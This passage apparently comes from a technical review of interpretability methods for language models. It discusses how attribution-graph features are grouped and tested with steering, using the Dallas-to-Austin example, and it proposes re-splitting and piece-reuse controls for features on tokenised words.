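Instead of the examples, ADAG uses measurements of how much each input token contributes to a feature's activation and how much the feature contributes to each likely output. An algorithm then groups features that are similar on both. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The researchers have to choose the number of groups. Because the measurements are per token, a feature that depends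 only on "Cal" and another that depends only on "ary" would have an input similarity of zero, even though both depend on "Calgary". Adding up the contributions within each word before comparing features would avoid this.

Patel and colleagues used a language model to group features by their written descriptions. This produced a group for the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, at about five cents per graph. The method saves time, but it has the same naming problem because it relies on descriptions of each feature's strongest examples. It also ignores each feature's layer and position, as they acknowledge.

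In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) address that problem more directly by measuring every feature's activation on several related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks at "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it also peaks at "the" and "as", typically just before "capital". They conclude that it promotes "capital" as the next word.

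To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, strengthened those for Texas, and checked whether the answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states with automatic groups, 38 with hand-made groups for Texas, and none with random features. The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to favour either method, and even the hand-made condition used automatic groups for the other 49 states. Across four kinds of question, the success rate ranged from 19% to 78%, compared with at most 8% for random features. An answer counted as correct if the output contained its first piece, so these rates share the weakness of first-piece scoring.

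### Two controls for a feature on a split word

Varying the prompt can show that a feature's label is wrong. For a split word, two more specific changes to the prompt distinguish features that respond to the whole word from features that respond to its pieces.

1. **Re-split the word.** Supply the same text as different token IDs, such as "Cal", "g", "a" and "ry", and check whether the feature moves to the new last piece.
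2. **Reuse the piece.** Find an unrelated word that ends in the same token, perhaps "estuary", and check whether the feature stays silent there.

Neither control is sufficient alone, because different kinds of feature can pass one of them:

| What the feature detects | After re-splitting "Calgary" | On "ary" in an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|
| Places in Canada | Active at the new last piece | Silent |
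| The token "ary" | Silent | Active |
| Words spelled with "-ary" at the end | Active at the new last piece | Active |
| The exact sequence "g", "ary" | Silent | Silent |

In the last row, the feature may also be inactive because the model failed to rebuild the word from the unfamiliar pieces. Asking the model to repeat the re-split word, or using the probe for failed rebuilding, helps show whether this happened. A single result may reflect one odd piece, so it also helps to try several words and splits.

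If the feature follows the word, its activation at the last piece can stand for the whole word. If it follows the token, the observer should report the activation as a property of that token and not combine it with activations at the word's other pieces.

A feature can pass both controls and still be narrower than its name suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for "living room" that identified the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Before saying that a feature represents a concept, an observer should also test it on a synonym or a translation.
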